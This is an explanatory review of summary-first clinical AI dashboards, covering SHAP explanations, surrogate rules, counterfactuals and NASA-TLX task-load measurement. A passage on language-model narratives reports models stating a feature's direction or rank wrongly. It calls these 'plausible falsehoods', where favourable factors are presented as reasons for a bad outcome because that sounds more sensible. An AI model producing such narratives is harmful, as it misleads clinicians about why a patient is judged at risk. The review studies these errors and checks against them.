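# Summary-first clinical AI dashboards and perceived task load

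## Prediction models, explanations and dashboards in clinical work

A clinical AI dashboard is a screen that shows clinicians a prediction model's output, explanations of that output, and patient data. Many prediction models are opaque, so clinicians see the result but not the reasons behind it. Explanations can provide some of those reasons, but each one takes up space on the screen and takes effort to read. Some designers therefore propose showing a short summary first and keeping the detail behind it. They aim to lower perceived task load, which is how demanding people say a task was, not how long it took or how well they did it.

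A nurse who opens a dashboard for diabetes risk might see five panels on one screen. One shows her patient's risk score as a doughnut chart with the word "High" in the middle. Another ranks the model's inputs, or features, such as blood glucose or body mass index (BMI), by importance. The other three show decision rules that separate diabetic from non-diabetic patients, histograms of the data behind the model, and a score for the quality of those data. This example combines two research prototypes. *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) gave nurses and physicians the risk score. *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) put the other four panels together, with the model's overall accuracy in place of a score for one patient.

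### Prediction models and decision support

A prediction model is a program that estimates an outcome for a new case from patterns in past cases. Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues used logistic regression, a statistical method that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. They trained the model on health records from five Slovenian primary care institutions, which included blood glucose, waist circumference, BMI, age and answers to a diabetes risk questionnaire. The model was right for 91% of the test cases. The designers divided the predicted probability into three levels: high (above 0.75), moderate (0.5 to 0.75) and low (below 0.5). Nurses see the level immediately and the exact percentage only when they point at the chart.

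Clinical decision support is software that uses patient data to help clinicians with diagnosis or treatment. In *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) date the first such systems, which ran on explicit rules, to the late 1950s. They divide a modern system into a back end, where machine learning models process electronic health records, and a front end, which shows patient data, alerts, recommendations and sometimes explanations. A dashboard is a front end in this sense.

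US law also bears on explanations. In December 2016 Congress removed certain decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on that exemption from the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A law firm's summary, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), lists the criteria. One is that the software's purpose must include enabling the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation when she decides about an individual patient. She must therefore be able to get at the basis, but the wording of the criterion does not settle whether it has to be on the first screen.

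### Kinds of explanation

In this setting, an explanation is an account, in words, numbers or charts, of why a model makes its predictions. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines explainability as the extent to which a system represents its decision-making in a way that is both understandable to people and faithful to the process. These aims can conflict, because a chart simple enough to read at a glance usually leaves out much of what went into the prediction.

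Most readers of a clinical dashboard know medicine or nursing but not machine learning. Before designing their own dashboard, Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues showed four healthcare workers in Maribor an existing one that explained diabetes risk with SHAP values, which assign each input feature a share of the prediction. The healthcare workers found the charts too complex and detailed. They wanted an easy way to find the factors raising a patient's risk without looking through every feature in the model, and they preferred line charts, bar charts and text that they could also use when talking to patients.

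Researchers sort explanations by scope and by subject. A global explanation describes how a model behaves over a whole population or dataset, and a local explanation describes why it gave its prediction for one patient. Gambetti and colleagues connect local explanations with justifying individual decisions and global ones with making the whole model transparent. A model-centric explanation describes what the model uses, such as feature importance or decision rules, while a data-centric explanation describes the distributions, odd values and quality of the training data. Scope and subject vary independently, and the two diabetes dashboards together include an example of each combination.

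| | Model-centric | Data-centric |
|---|---|---|
| **Global** | A ranking of all features by their importance to the model's predictions across the dataset | A histogram of each feature across all patients, with the average and any extreme values marked |
| **Local** | The factors behind one patient's risk, each with a percentage for its influence, in red if it raises the risk and green if it lowers it | One patient's BMI or waist circumference next to the distribution for the whole patient population |

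Global and local explanations can overlap. A chart that compares one patient's BMI with everyone else's is about that patient, but it also shows the wider population. Participants in the 2023 study preferred this mixture to the other explanations they were offered.

On the nurse's crowded screen, the feature ranking and the decision rules are global and model-centric, while the histograms and the quality score are global and data-centric, so none of the four is about her patient. That is a poor match for what health professionals tend to ask for. Liu and colleagues reviewed 22 studies and found that professionals mostly stressed local explanations, such as the features that mattered in a particular case. In Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues' interviews about their all-global dashboards, 11 of 30 healthcare workers thought that local explanations would make the global ones more useful.

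### Three uses of a dashboard

How much of this a clinician needs depends on what she is doing, and people open these dashboards for at least three different purposes.

The most familiar use of these dashboards is deciding about one patient. Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues designed theirs so that a nurse or physician could see how serious a patient's risk was, compare the patient with others, and suggest ways to lower the risk. They therefore listed only contributing factors that a patient can change, such as BMI, waist circumference and physical activity, and left out age and gender. A nurse in the middle of a consultation may need little more than the risk level and a few of these factors.

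To judge whether to trust a model at all, clinicians need other information, including its accuracy, the origin of its training data and the known faults in those data. The model in the 2024 dashboard was right for 80% of its test cases, but its training data came from 768 patients, all Pima Indian women over the age of 21. A nurse with a male patient in Slovenia would have good reason to doubt the prediction for him, but a list of the factors behind his score would not show her why. Nineteen of the 30 interviewees in the 2024 study considered openness about data problems important for understanding and trust. Thirteen also thought that such information was crucial for medical researchers but less relevant for healthcare workers, so even health workers do not agree on how much of it a dashboard should show everyone.

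Participants in the 2024 study tried to make a model more accurate by changing its training data and retraining it, which is a less obvious job for a nurse. They could drop a feature they thought irrelevant (such as diastolic blood pressure), exclude patients over 80, or let the system correct problems such as outliers. Several features had an abnormally high number of zeros, and one interviewee suspected that these extreme values came from a fault in the system, not from the patients. Someone doing this work needs the histograms and the quality score, but the nurse in her consultation could probably do without both.

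It follows that nobody can pick the right summary for a dashboard without knowing which of these jobs it is for.

### Summary first, detail on request

An all-at-once dashboard, like the nurse's, shows all its explanations on one screen. A layered dashboard opens with a summary view, which holds only high-level information, and lets the user open a drill-down view, a further screen or panel with more detail. This layering is a form of progressive disclosure, a design pattern that shows the essentials first and reveals the rest on request or in steps. In *Progressive Disclosure*, the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen limits the term to details the user asks to see, and treats a fixed sequence of steps, as in a set-up wizard, as a separate pattern called staged disclosure.

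Summary-first design is much older than clinical AI. Xerox introduced an office computer called the Star in 1981, and several of its designers later looked back on it in *The Xerox Star* (Johnson, Roberts and colleagues, 1989). They complained that many computer systems overwhelmed people with choices and output, as if every piece of information were equally interesting to them. Their remedy, progressive disclosure, was to hide detail until users asked for it or needed it. On the Star, the page layout form had no boxes for the text and position of running headers until the user specified that the document would have them. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that the design relied on assumptions about which settings people would seldom change. A clinical dashboard with a summary view relies on similar assumptions about what clinicians will seldom need to read.

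At IBM, John Carroll tested a related idea on beginners. *Presentation and Form in User Interface Architecture* (Carroll, 1983) described a "staged" interface, in which designers can switch layers of functions on and off. Carroll and his colleagues modified a commercial word processor so that its menus looked unchanged, but a beginner who chose one of the troublesome advanced functions got only a message that it was not available. Learners on this Training System reached the typing screen and began work in less than half the time taken by the best group on the full system. By the end of the experiment, they could type and print a simple letter more than twice as fast. They also reduced the share of their time spent on errors by more than the other learners did, and over 90% of that improvement concerned errors that the Training System did not block. Carroll took this as a sign that they understood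 the system better and had not merely been prevented from making errors. *Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System* (Carroll and Carrithers, 1984) reported more efficient learning in two experiments, one with people who learned by doing and one with people who learned from a book.

Nielsen treats the training-wheels work as the classic evidence for progressive disclosure. It is good evidence that beginners learn a program faster when its advanced functions are disabled, but it is only an analogy for a clinical dashboard. Carroll left the disabled functions visible, so his learners had as much on the screen as other users. They were also learning to operate a word processor rather than reading explanations of a prediction, and he reported results on speed, errors, knowledge and attitudes to work, not on how demanding the task felt.

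The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (1996) offered a version closer to data displays in *The Eyes Have It*: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". Users see the whole collection of items, zoom in on those that interest them, filter out the others, and select an item or group to get its details, usually in a pop-up window. One of his examples was LifeLines, a display intended for medical histories. It gave a compact overview of a patient's record over time, and clicking on a medication brought up the related visit report, prescription and lab test. Shneiderman based the advice on long design experience, having rediscovered it in ten projects, and called it only a starting point.

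### Two separate questions

Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues found that healthcare workers who had data-centric and model-centric explanations together rated their task load higher on the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, than those who had only one kind. They recommended a summary view with the detail behind it. This is a natural recommendation, but whether combining explanations raises task load and whether a summary view lowers it are separate questions that need different evidence.

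Researchers can test whether more explanation raises perceived task load by giving people dashboards with different amounts of content and comparing their ratings, as the 2024 study did. To test whether layering the same explanation lowers the load, they need to give two groups identical content, showing it all at once to one group and behind a summary to the other.

A positive answer to the question about content does not settle the question about layering. If the nurse's task requires her to open every panel, she reads as much as she would have on the crowded screen, and she also has to find each panel and remember what was in the last one. If she can finish after opening two, her load may well fall because she has read less, but it then matters whether the panels she left closed contained anything she needed.

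## What the summary and the detail contain: global and local explanations

A nurse who leaves a panel closed misses whatever it contains that the summary view leaves out. Much of a clinical AI dashboard's content starts as a table of numbers, with a row for each patient and a column for each feature. Designers summarize the table by averaging the numbers, grouping them into ranges, replacing them with rules or having a language model describe them, and each method loses different information.

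### SHAP values for one patient

To work out each feature's share of a prediction, its SHAP value, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used a rule from game theory that divides a group's winnings among the players. The calculation needs a trained model, the patient's feature values and a dataset of other patients:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(f_{S \cup \{i\}}(x) - f_S(x)\bigr)$$

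Here $\phi_i$ is the SHAP value of feature $i$ for the patient $x$. $F$ is the set of all the model's features, and $S$ is any group of features that does not include $i$, which may be empty. $|F|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of features in each, and ! means factorial (3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1). $f_S(x)$ is the model's expected prediction given only the patient's values for the features in $S$, and $f_{S \cup \{i\}}(x)$ is its expected prediction given feature $i$ as well. The large sigma adds up the results for every possible group $S$.

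The formula amounts to revealing the patient's features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in the expected prediction when feature $i$ is revealed. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

In an invented example, a diabetes model uses three features: glucose, BMI and insulin. For one patient, revealing her insulin raises the expected risk by 0.24 if insulin is revealed first, by 0.27 if it is second (after either of the others) and by 0.30 if it is last. The features can be revealed in six orders, and insulin takes each position in two of them, so its SHAP value is the average, (2 × 0.24 + 2 × 0.27 + 2 × 0.30) / 6 = 0.27.

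A patient's SHAP values add up to her prediction, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_M$$

$M$ is the number of features, and $\phi_0$ is the baseline, the average prediction over the training data. This average is the model's expected prediction when nothing is known about the patient. The table applies the sum to three invented patients. Patient 3 is the one from the calculation above.

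| Invented example | Baseline | Glucose | BMI | Insulin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 0.35 | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.01 | 0.66 |
| Patient 2 | 0.35 | −0.18 | −0.12 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| Patient 3 | 0.35 | +0.22 | +0.08 | +0.27 | 0.92 |
| Average size, ignoring signs | | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | |

On screen, each row usually becomes a bar chart, with bars pointing one way for features that raise the risk and the other way for features that lower it. A summary view may have room for only the top one or two features. Patient 3's risk is 0.57 above the baseline, and a summary that lists insulin and glucose accounts for 0.49 of that difference.

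The number of feature groups doubles with every feature added, so for many models software can only estimate SHAP values. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents a fast way to calculate them exactly for models built from decision trees.

Even exact SHAP values are easy to misread. They compare a patient with the average of the training data, so a model trained on high-risk people has a high baseline, and an ordinary patient's features may appear to protect her. The scale can also mislead readers. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) plots SHAP values for a survival model in log odds of death, not in probability. On that scale, a SHAP value of +1 raises one patient's risk from 50% to 73%, but another's only from 95% to 98%.

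Computing $f_S(x)$ also requires a choice about how to fill in the missing features, because most models cannot run without them. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. The "observational" version uses values from patients who resemble this one on the known features. The "interventional" version, which is more common because it is easier to compute, uses values from patients in general. It can therefore run the model on unrealistic combinations, such as a very high BMI with a very small waist. Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP is the only method of its kind with local accuracy and two other desirable properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the proof applies only after someone has chosen how to fill in the missing values. Two dashboards could therefore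 show different SHAP values for the same patient and model without either being in error.

### From local values to a global ranking

To build a global ranking, software takes the SHAP values of many patients, ignores the signs and averages the sizes for each feature:

$$I_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} |\phi_i(x_k)|$$

$I_i$ is the global importance of feature $i$, $n$ is the number of patients, $x_k$ is the $k$-th patient, and the vertical bars mean that the sign is ignored. In the last row of the table, which gives the result for the three invented patients, glucose scores 0.20 and insulin 0.10, so a bar chart would show glucose as twice as important. For patient 3, however, insulin matters most, so the chart would mislead a nurse who used it to explain this patient's risk, even though it is correct for the group.

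An average does not show whether a feature matters a little to every patient or a lot to a few. BMI and insulin get bars of the same length, but BMI moves every patient's risk by about 0.10, while insulin hardly affects two patients and dominates the prediction for the third.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues found the second pattern in real data. They used 79 features of 14,407 people in a US health survey to train a model to predict death over twenty years. Many medical tests had little effect on the prediction for most people but a very large effect for a few with abnormal results. Such tests come low in a global ranking, but a clinician would probably want to see them first for those few patients.

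The averages also drop the sign. Glucose lowers the risk of patient 2 and raises that of the other two, but the bar of 0.20 does not show this. Keeping the signs when averaging would be worse, because positive and negative values cancel. Glucose would fall to +0.08, just behind insulin at about +0.09. Some features have no overall direction. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) proved this in *φ-Table* with a simple model in which both high and low values of a feature raise the prediction. The feature can top the importance ranking even though the best straight line through its effect is flat. They propose printing a direction next to each importance score, along with its uncertainty and a measure of how well a straight line describes the model.

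A short bar also doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function that depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every point in the data. This is possible because interventional SHAP also runs the function on combinations of feature values that never occur, and they chose the function's values there so that the effects cancelled. Because they built the case deliberately, it shows that this can happen but not how often. Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the averages.

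The beeswarm plots that Lundberg, Erion and colleagues use avoid several of these losses. Each feature has a row of dots, one for each person, positioned by SHAP value and coloured by the feature's value. Direction, spread and rare large effects remain visible. But the plots are a lot to read for someone without training in machine learning, so they suit a drill-down view better than a summary.

### Surrogate decision rules

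A surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate a complicated one. It is trained on the patients' features and the original model's predictions, not the patients' true outcomes. If the surrogate is a small decision tree or a list of rules, the dashboard can display it, for example as "if glucose is above 140 and BMI is above 30, predict diabetes" (an invented rule). Bhattacharya and colleagues used a software package called skope-rules to produce the rules on their 2024 diabetes dashboard in this way.

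Those rules are global, but rules can also be local. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) generated rules and other explanations for a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. One rule, for a patient whose predicted risk was in the top 5%, listed a lactate level above 1.4 and, about five hours later, a respiratory rate above 20, a heart rate above 92 and more than 21% oxygen in the air supplied. As long as those four conditions held, changes to the patient's other measurements were unlikely to move the prediction out of the top 5%.

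A surrogate usually fails by disagreeing with the model it stands for. Researchers call the degree of agreement fidelity. In *ReasonX* (2026), a surrogate tree three levels deep reached a fidelity of 0.921, so the tree and the model gave different answers in about one case in thirteen. A deeper tree would agree more often, but its rules would be longer, and designers of a summary view want short rules.

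A surrogate can also agree well with the model on average but poorly for the patient on the screen. Some local surrogates are trained on made-up cases scattered around the real one. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted such surrogates at 50 points where a model was almost undecided between two classes. The average squared difference between surrogate and model was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the point itself, so the explanation was less accurate near the case it was supposed to explain. In census data, about 73% of the made-up cases were impossible because they broke a physical limit, such as by including a negative capital gain, and preserving the correlations between features did not reduce this figure.

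*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, describes fidelity figures calculated for each class, for each rule and for the neighbourhood of one case, as well as overall. A figure for each rule would be the most useful to a clinician because she could read it beside the rule, but it would still measure only agreement with the model. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports surrogates that closely matched a neural network's predictions but predicted the real outcomes less well than the network did, so a rule can describe most of a model's behaviour and still miss the part that makes the model accurate.

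### Counterfactuals and what-if controls

A counterfactual is a local explanation describing a small change to a patient's data that would alter the prediction. Generating one requires the patient's values, the model, a threshold to cross and, ideally, a list of which features may change. For the deterioration model, Brown and colleagues used a method that replaces as few features as possible with values from other patients. In one example, a lower heart rate, a lower respiratory rate, higher blood pressure and less supplemental oxygen would have taken the patient out of the top 5% of risk. The screen showed the patient's actual measurements as blue lines and the replacements as dotted red lines.

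Readers cannot work out a counterfactual from SHAP values. Patient 1 in the invented example has a prediction of 0.66 and a SHAP value of +0.20 for glucose, but this does not mean that a normal glucose level would lower her prediction to 0.46. The SHAP value compares her glucose with the mixture of levels in the data, averaged over cases in which different combinations of her other features are known. Finding her prediction at a normal glucose level requires running the model again with that level.

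*Fair Recourse for All* (2026) states that a good counterfactual should change the prediction, use realistic values, stay close to the original case, alter few features, and alter only features that the person can change. Programs often meet only the first requirement. *FCx* (2026) points out that these failures matter because people often read counterfactuals as practical advice. *RealAC* (2025) gives the example of telling someone to take more steps without walking any further.

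Brown and colleagues' oxygen example shows how dangerous that reading could be. Patients who need extra oxygen tend to be very ill, so a model can learn to associate it with high risk. A nurse who turned the oxygen down would improve the score but might harm the patient. A counterfactual describes what would change the model's output, so a separate causal argument is needed to show that the same change would help the patient. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) therefore suggests using causal models to check that people can usefully act on the proposed changes.

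With a what-if control, the user changes an input herself, usually by moving a slider, and the dashboard shows the new prediction. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) offered both what-if controls and automatic counterfactuals for a heart disease model, and kept the automatic ones within the range of the training data. Range limits on individual sliders would help less than they appear to, because values that are each normal can still form an impossible combination, and the model will still return a prediction that looks reliable.

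### Summaries of the training data

Besides its histograms and quality score, Bhattacharya and colleagues' 2024 dashboard had another global data-centric panel, "key insights", which gave the percentage of biased or extreme values in each feature. The panel displayed four insights and put the rest in pop-up notes, so even this all-at-once dashboard hid a little detail.

Each histogram shows only one feature, so a set of them doesn't show which combinations of features appear in the data. The data may include many older patients and many thin ones, but no thin older patients. A nurse checking the histograms would see that a thin older patient falls well within the range of both, even though the model's prediction would not be based on data from similar patients.

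A data-quality score compresses the records much further. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest checking for problems such as outliers, redundant records, closely correlated features, skewed values and too few cases of one outcome, and giving each problem equal weight. Their dashboard labelled the resulting score good above 80, moderate from 50 to 80 and poor below 50.

The labels can hide a large change in the score and exaggerate a small one, which matters when someone is trying to repair the data. A nurse who raised the score from 51 to 79 would still see "moderate", but raising it from 79 to 81 would change the label to "good". Burger notes that risk scores have the same problem, since a cut-off of 0.5 puts probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 in the same class. Printing the number beside the label takes almost no space and prevents most of this loss of information.

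It does not recover the information lost when the separate checks were combined into one score. A dataset full of duplicates and a dataset with hardly any diabetic patients can both score 70, though they need different repairs. Problems that no check covers do not affect the score. For example, none of the checks listed above would reveal that the 2024 dashboard's training data included no men.

### Summaries written by a language model

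To make these numbers easier to read, designers increasingly ask a large language model to turn them into a paragraph. *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* describes a typical prompt, which includes the patient's SHAP values with their directions, ordered by size, statistics for comparison (for instance, that 26.60% of patients returned within 30 days), and the cut-offs between low and high risk. In *NEURON* (2026), a system for clinical explanations, narratives scored 0.793 on a measure of sense-making, against 0.270 for the SHAP output alone. The narratives also mentioned features that accounted for 94% of the total SHAP credit.

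A narrative can depart from its source by giving a feature the wrong value, direction or rank. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reports how often each kind of error occurred when five language models explained 400 unfavourable predictions about loans, jobs and education, using the top three SHAP features for each prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right direction 98.6% of the time and the right rank 92.4% of the time. The much smaller GPT-4o mini stated 95.5% of the feature values correctly, but gave the right direction only 71.2% of the time and the right rank 72.5% of the time. A reader who checked only whether the values matched the record would have missed most of GPT-4o mini's errors.

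Most of the wrong directions were what the authors call plausible falsehoods, in which the language model presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome, because that sounded more sensible. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. The two small models misdescribed more than half of all favourable features in this way, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the datasets was medical, but the pattern is worrying for clinical use because such narratives are most likely to be wrong when the prediction model has learned something strange, which is when a clinician most needs to know what it has learned. For patient 3 in the invented example, a writer relying on general knowledge about diabetes might well put glucose before insulin.

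The direct clinical evidence comes from smaller tests. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) compared a language model's explanations with SHAP values for 14 intensive care patients. The explanations agreed with the predicted risk level in 92.9% of cases, but half of them cited none of the top SHAP features.

One safeguard is to check the text automatically. In He and Martens (2026), *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, a language model extracts the rank, direction and value that a narrative gives for each feature, and a simple program compares them with the SHAP table. A second language model then rewrites the text to correct any mismatch. With the best model tested, three rounds reduced the number of unfaithful narratives by 90%. The program checks only rank, direction and value, so an invented medical reason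 for a correct number would pass. *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* describes instructing the language model not to add causal claims, diagnoses or treatment advice, a restriction aimed at that gap. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* recommends also recording which SHAP values support each statement, which would let a clinician or auditor trace the statement to its source.

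Barbu and colleagues went further and kept the results from the language model, so it cannot misreport them. The model reads the user's question and selects a function, such as the SHAP calculation for patient 42, and the software displays the output in a fixed template. The model can still request the wrong calculation. The six models the team tested made the correct function calls, or correctly made none, in 72% to 90% of 343 test turns.

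### When a summary is faithful to the detail beneath it

Faithfulness can be partly measured. *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) treats each general statement about a model as a rule and gives it three scores. Coverage is the share of cases to which the rule applies, validity is the share of those cases in which it is true, and sharpness is how narrow a claim it makes. The paper tests the method on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or not. In one review, the word "memorable" had a SHAP value of 0.48, which suggests that words more positive than "memorable" should have values at least as high. Only 3.1% of such words did. To be right 90% of the time, the rule had to allow any value from −0.01 to 1, a range so wide that it predicted almost nothing.

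The same test works on the three invented patients. "Insulin changes the risk by less than 0.05" applies to all of them but is true of only two. Raising the limit to 0.30 makes the statement true of all three, but it then gives a nurse very little information. Instead of relying on a single general statement, *ExplainReduce* (2025) selects a small set of local explanations and calculates the proportion of cases that at least one of them explains within a set margin of error. A summary view built this way could warn the nurse when none of the selected explanations fits her patient within that margin.

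A faithful summary must come from the same version of the model and data as the drill-down view, and the software must update both when someone retrains the model. Statements about one patient must rest on that patient's own values, and statements about the population must be labeled as such because users confuse the two. The summary should list factors in the same order and with the same direction as the detail, give the combined size of any it omits, and show a banded score with its number. If a statement comes from a surrogate model or an average, someone must have checked that it holds for patients like this one.

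For patient 3, a summary that met these conditions would fit on one line: predicted risk 0.92, average 0.35, insulin +0.27, glucose +0.22, other factors +0.08. "High risk, mainly because of glucose" would be shorter and would match the global ranking, but it would be wrong for this patient, whose insulin contributed more than glucose to the prediction.

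## How perceived task load is defined and measured

To measure perceived task load, researchers have to ask users how demanding a dashboard feels, and the score depends partly on how and when they ask. Shortening a summary may make a dashboard feel easier to use even when the shorter version is wrong.

### Load, time, accuracy and usability

The NASA-TLX dates from 1988, when Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, defined workload as the cost to a person of reaching a particular level of performance. This cost depends on the person's skills, perceptions and circumstances as well as on the task, so two nurses can use the same dashboard equally well and find it unequally demanding. Not everyone accepts the definition. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, cite a review that found 68 definitions of mental workload. (HCI is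 human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers.)

Perceived task load matters in its own right. Hart and Staveland point out that people who consider their workload excessive may act as though they were overloaded even when the task is objectively easy, for instance by skipping parts of it or accepting a lower standard.

Completion time is a poor substitute for asking people how demanding a task was. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, had people fill in a long or a short version of the NASA-TLX and then rate how demanding that had been. The long version took a median of 156 seconds and the short one 81, but time pressure contributed little to the load of either. The clearest difference was in frustration, which had a median rating of 70 for the long version and 40 for the short one. Only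 17 people completed these two versions, so the results are just an illustration.

Accuracy also doesn't always reflect load. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies and noted that people sometimes do a difficult task well while under unacceptable strain. A job that involves little more than watching for rare events can also be very demanding because it is boring.

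Findings differ on whether perceived task load is related to usability, or how easy and satisfying a system is to use. Babaei and colleagues describe three studies of web design that found the two to be independent, and other work that links them. Physiological measures, such as heart activity or eye movements, do not rely on anyone's opinion, but their results often differ from those of questionnaires and from one another. Each measure may pick up a different part of workload, or there may be no single quantity to measure. De Winter (2014), in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, describes the view that concepts such as workload do not reflect an empirical reality and are useful only if they predict something.

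### Cognitive load theory

Cognitive load theory, which comes from educational psychology, gives a reason to expect layering to help. It starts from the fact that people can hold only a little new information in working memory at once. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merriënboer and Paas, 2019) reviews two decades of work on the theory.

Cognitive load theory divides load into three parts. Intrinsic load comes from the task itself, so it is higher for a nurse weighing five interacting risk factors than for one checking a single blood test. Extraneous load comes from the presentation, such as a crowded screen or an unfamiliar chart. Germane load is the effort that goes into learning, such as working out what a model usually predicts for older patients.

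Designers use layering to reduce extraneous load. The patient's condition remains as complicated as before, and so does the model.

Two common sources of extraneous load are split attention and redundancy. Split attention occurs when people have to combine information that is in different places and makes little sense separately, such as a chart and a key on the other side of the screen. Redundancy occurs when they have to process the same information twice, or information they don't need. For example, a feature ranking and a set of decision rules may both show that high glucose raises the risk, but a nurse has to read both to find that out.

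A summary view can remove the redundancy by hiding one of the two panels, but it can also make split attention worse. A nurse comparing the BMI in the summary with a histogram in the drill-down view may have to remember one while she looks at the other. The theory therefore supports layering only where designers keep the things people need to compare in the same view.

Help that suits beginners can burden experts, an effect that psychologists call expertise reversal. An expert who knows what an explanation contains still has to read it and match it with her own knowledge, which takes up working memory. Researchers have studied the effect since the mid-1990s and have found full reversals, but more often partial ones, in which the kind of instruction makes a significant difference to beginners or experts but not both.

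A clinician can be familiar with some of the information on a screen and new to the rest. A nurse, for example, would not need a note explaining BMI but might be unable to read the chart without one explaining SHAP values. If both notes were hidden behind the same button, she would avoid the redundant one but could miss the one she needs.

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026), a review of 21 studies, distinguishes extraneous load from verification burden, the work of checking an AI system's output against one's own judgment. Redesigning a dashboard would not remove verification burden, because checking is part of supervising the system. None of the 21 studies measured this burden with a validated instrument.

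The NASA-TLX doesn't separate these kinds of load either. A nurse who rates mental demand as high may be struggling with the case or the chart, or learning something useful. Babaei and colleagues advise researchers not to treat workload and cognitive load as the same thing. To measure cognitive load, they recommend questionnaires made for that purpose, including one designed to rate its three parts separately.

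### The six scales and their weights

To develop the index, Hart and Staveland collected ratings of ten possible workload factors from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulations. They kept six scales. On the original form, people marked a 12-centimetre line between two extremes, usually "low" and "high", and the researchers converted the mark to a number up to 100. The extremes on the performance scale are "good" and "poor", so a low number means the person thinks they did well.

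The full procedure also includes weights. The six scales form 15 possible pairs, and for each pair the person chooses the one that contributed more to her workload. A scale's weight is the number of times she chose it, from 0 to 5, and the six weights always add up to 15. The two versions of the total are

$$\text{Raw TLX} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} r_i \qquad\qquad \text{Weighted TLX} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

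where $r_i$ is the rating on scale $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The table gives invented answers from a nurse who has just used the crowded dashboard.

| Scale | What she rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, turning, controlling | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 55 | 3 | 165 |
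| Performance | Her success at the task, from good (0) to poor (100) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | How hard she had to work to do that well | 65 | 4 | 260 |
| Frustration | Feeling insecure, irritated or stressed | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | | 270 | 15 | 885 |

Her raw score is 270 / 6 = 45, and her weighted score is 885 / 15 = 59. The weighted score is higher because she gave the most weight to the scales she rated highest. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo found a similar gap in real answers, where the people who completed the long version averaged 51.81 without the weights and 65.29 with them. It would therefore be a serious mistake to compare a raw score from one study with a weighted score from another.

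Hart and Staveland introduced weights because people mean different things by workload. They first based the weights on each person's general idea of workload. This reduced disagreement between raters, but the weighted scores were hardly more sensitive to changes in a task than a single overall rating. They then proposed that people choose weights for each kind of task after doing it. However, Hart's later article describes people choosing weights at the start of a study, based on their personal definitions of workload. Researchers who report "weighted" scores may therefore have used either procedure.

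Many researchers now leave the weights out. Hart found 29 studies that compared the raw and weighted versions, and the raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in others still. She concluded that "it seems you can take your pick." Babaei and colleagues prefer the raw version, partly because the weighting method is arbitrary. No scale can receive more than a third of the total weight, however much it matters, and if a person ranks the scales consistently, the lowest-ranked one gets no weight.

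The raw version has a drawback for dashboard studies because it counts physical demand as much as mental demand. If a redesign lowered the nurse's mental demand from 70 to 55 and changed nothing else, her raw score would fall by only 2.5 points, while her weighted score would fall by 5. A researcher who looked only at the raw score could easily miss an improvement that the nurse had noticed.

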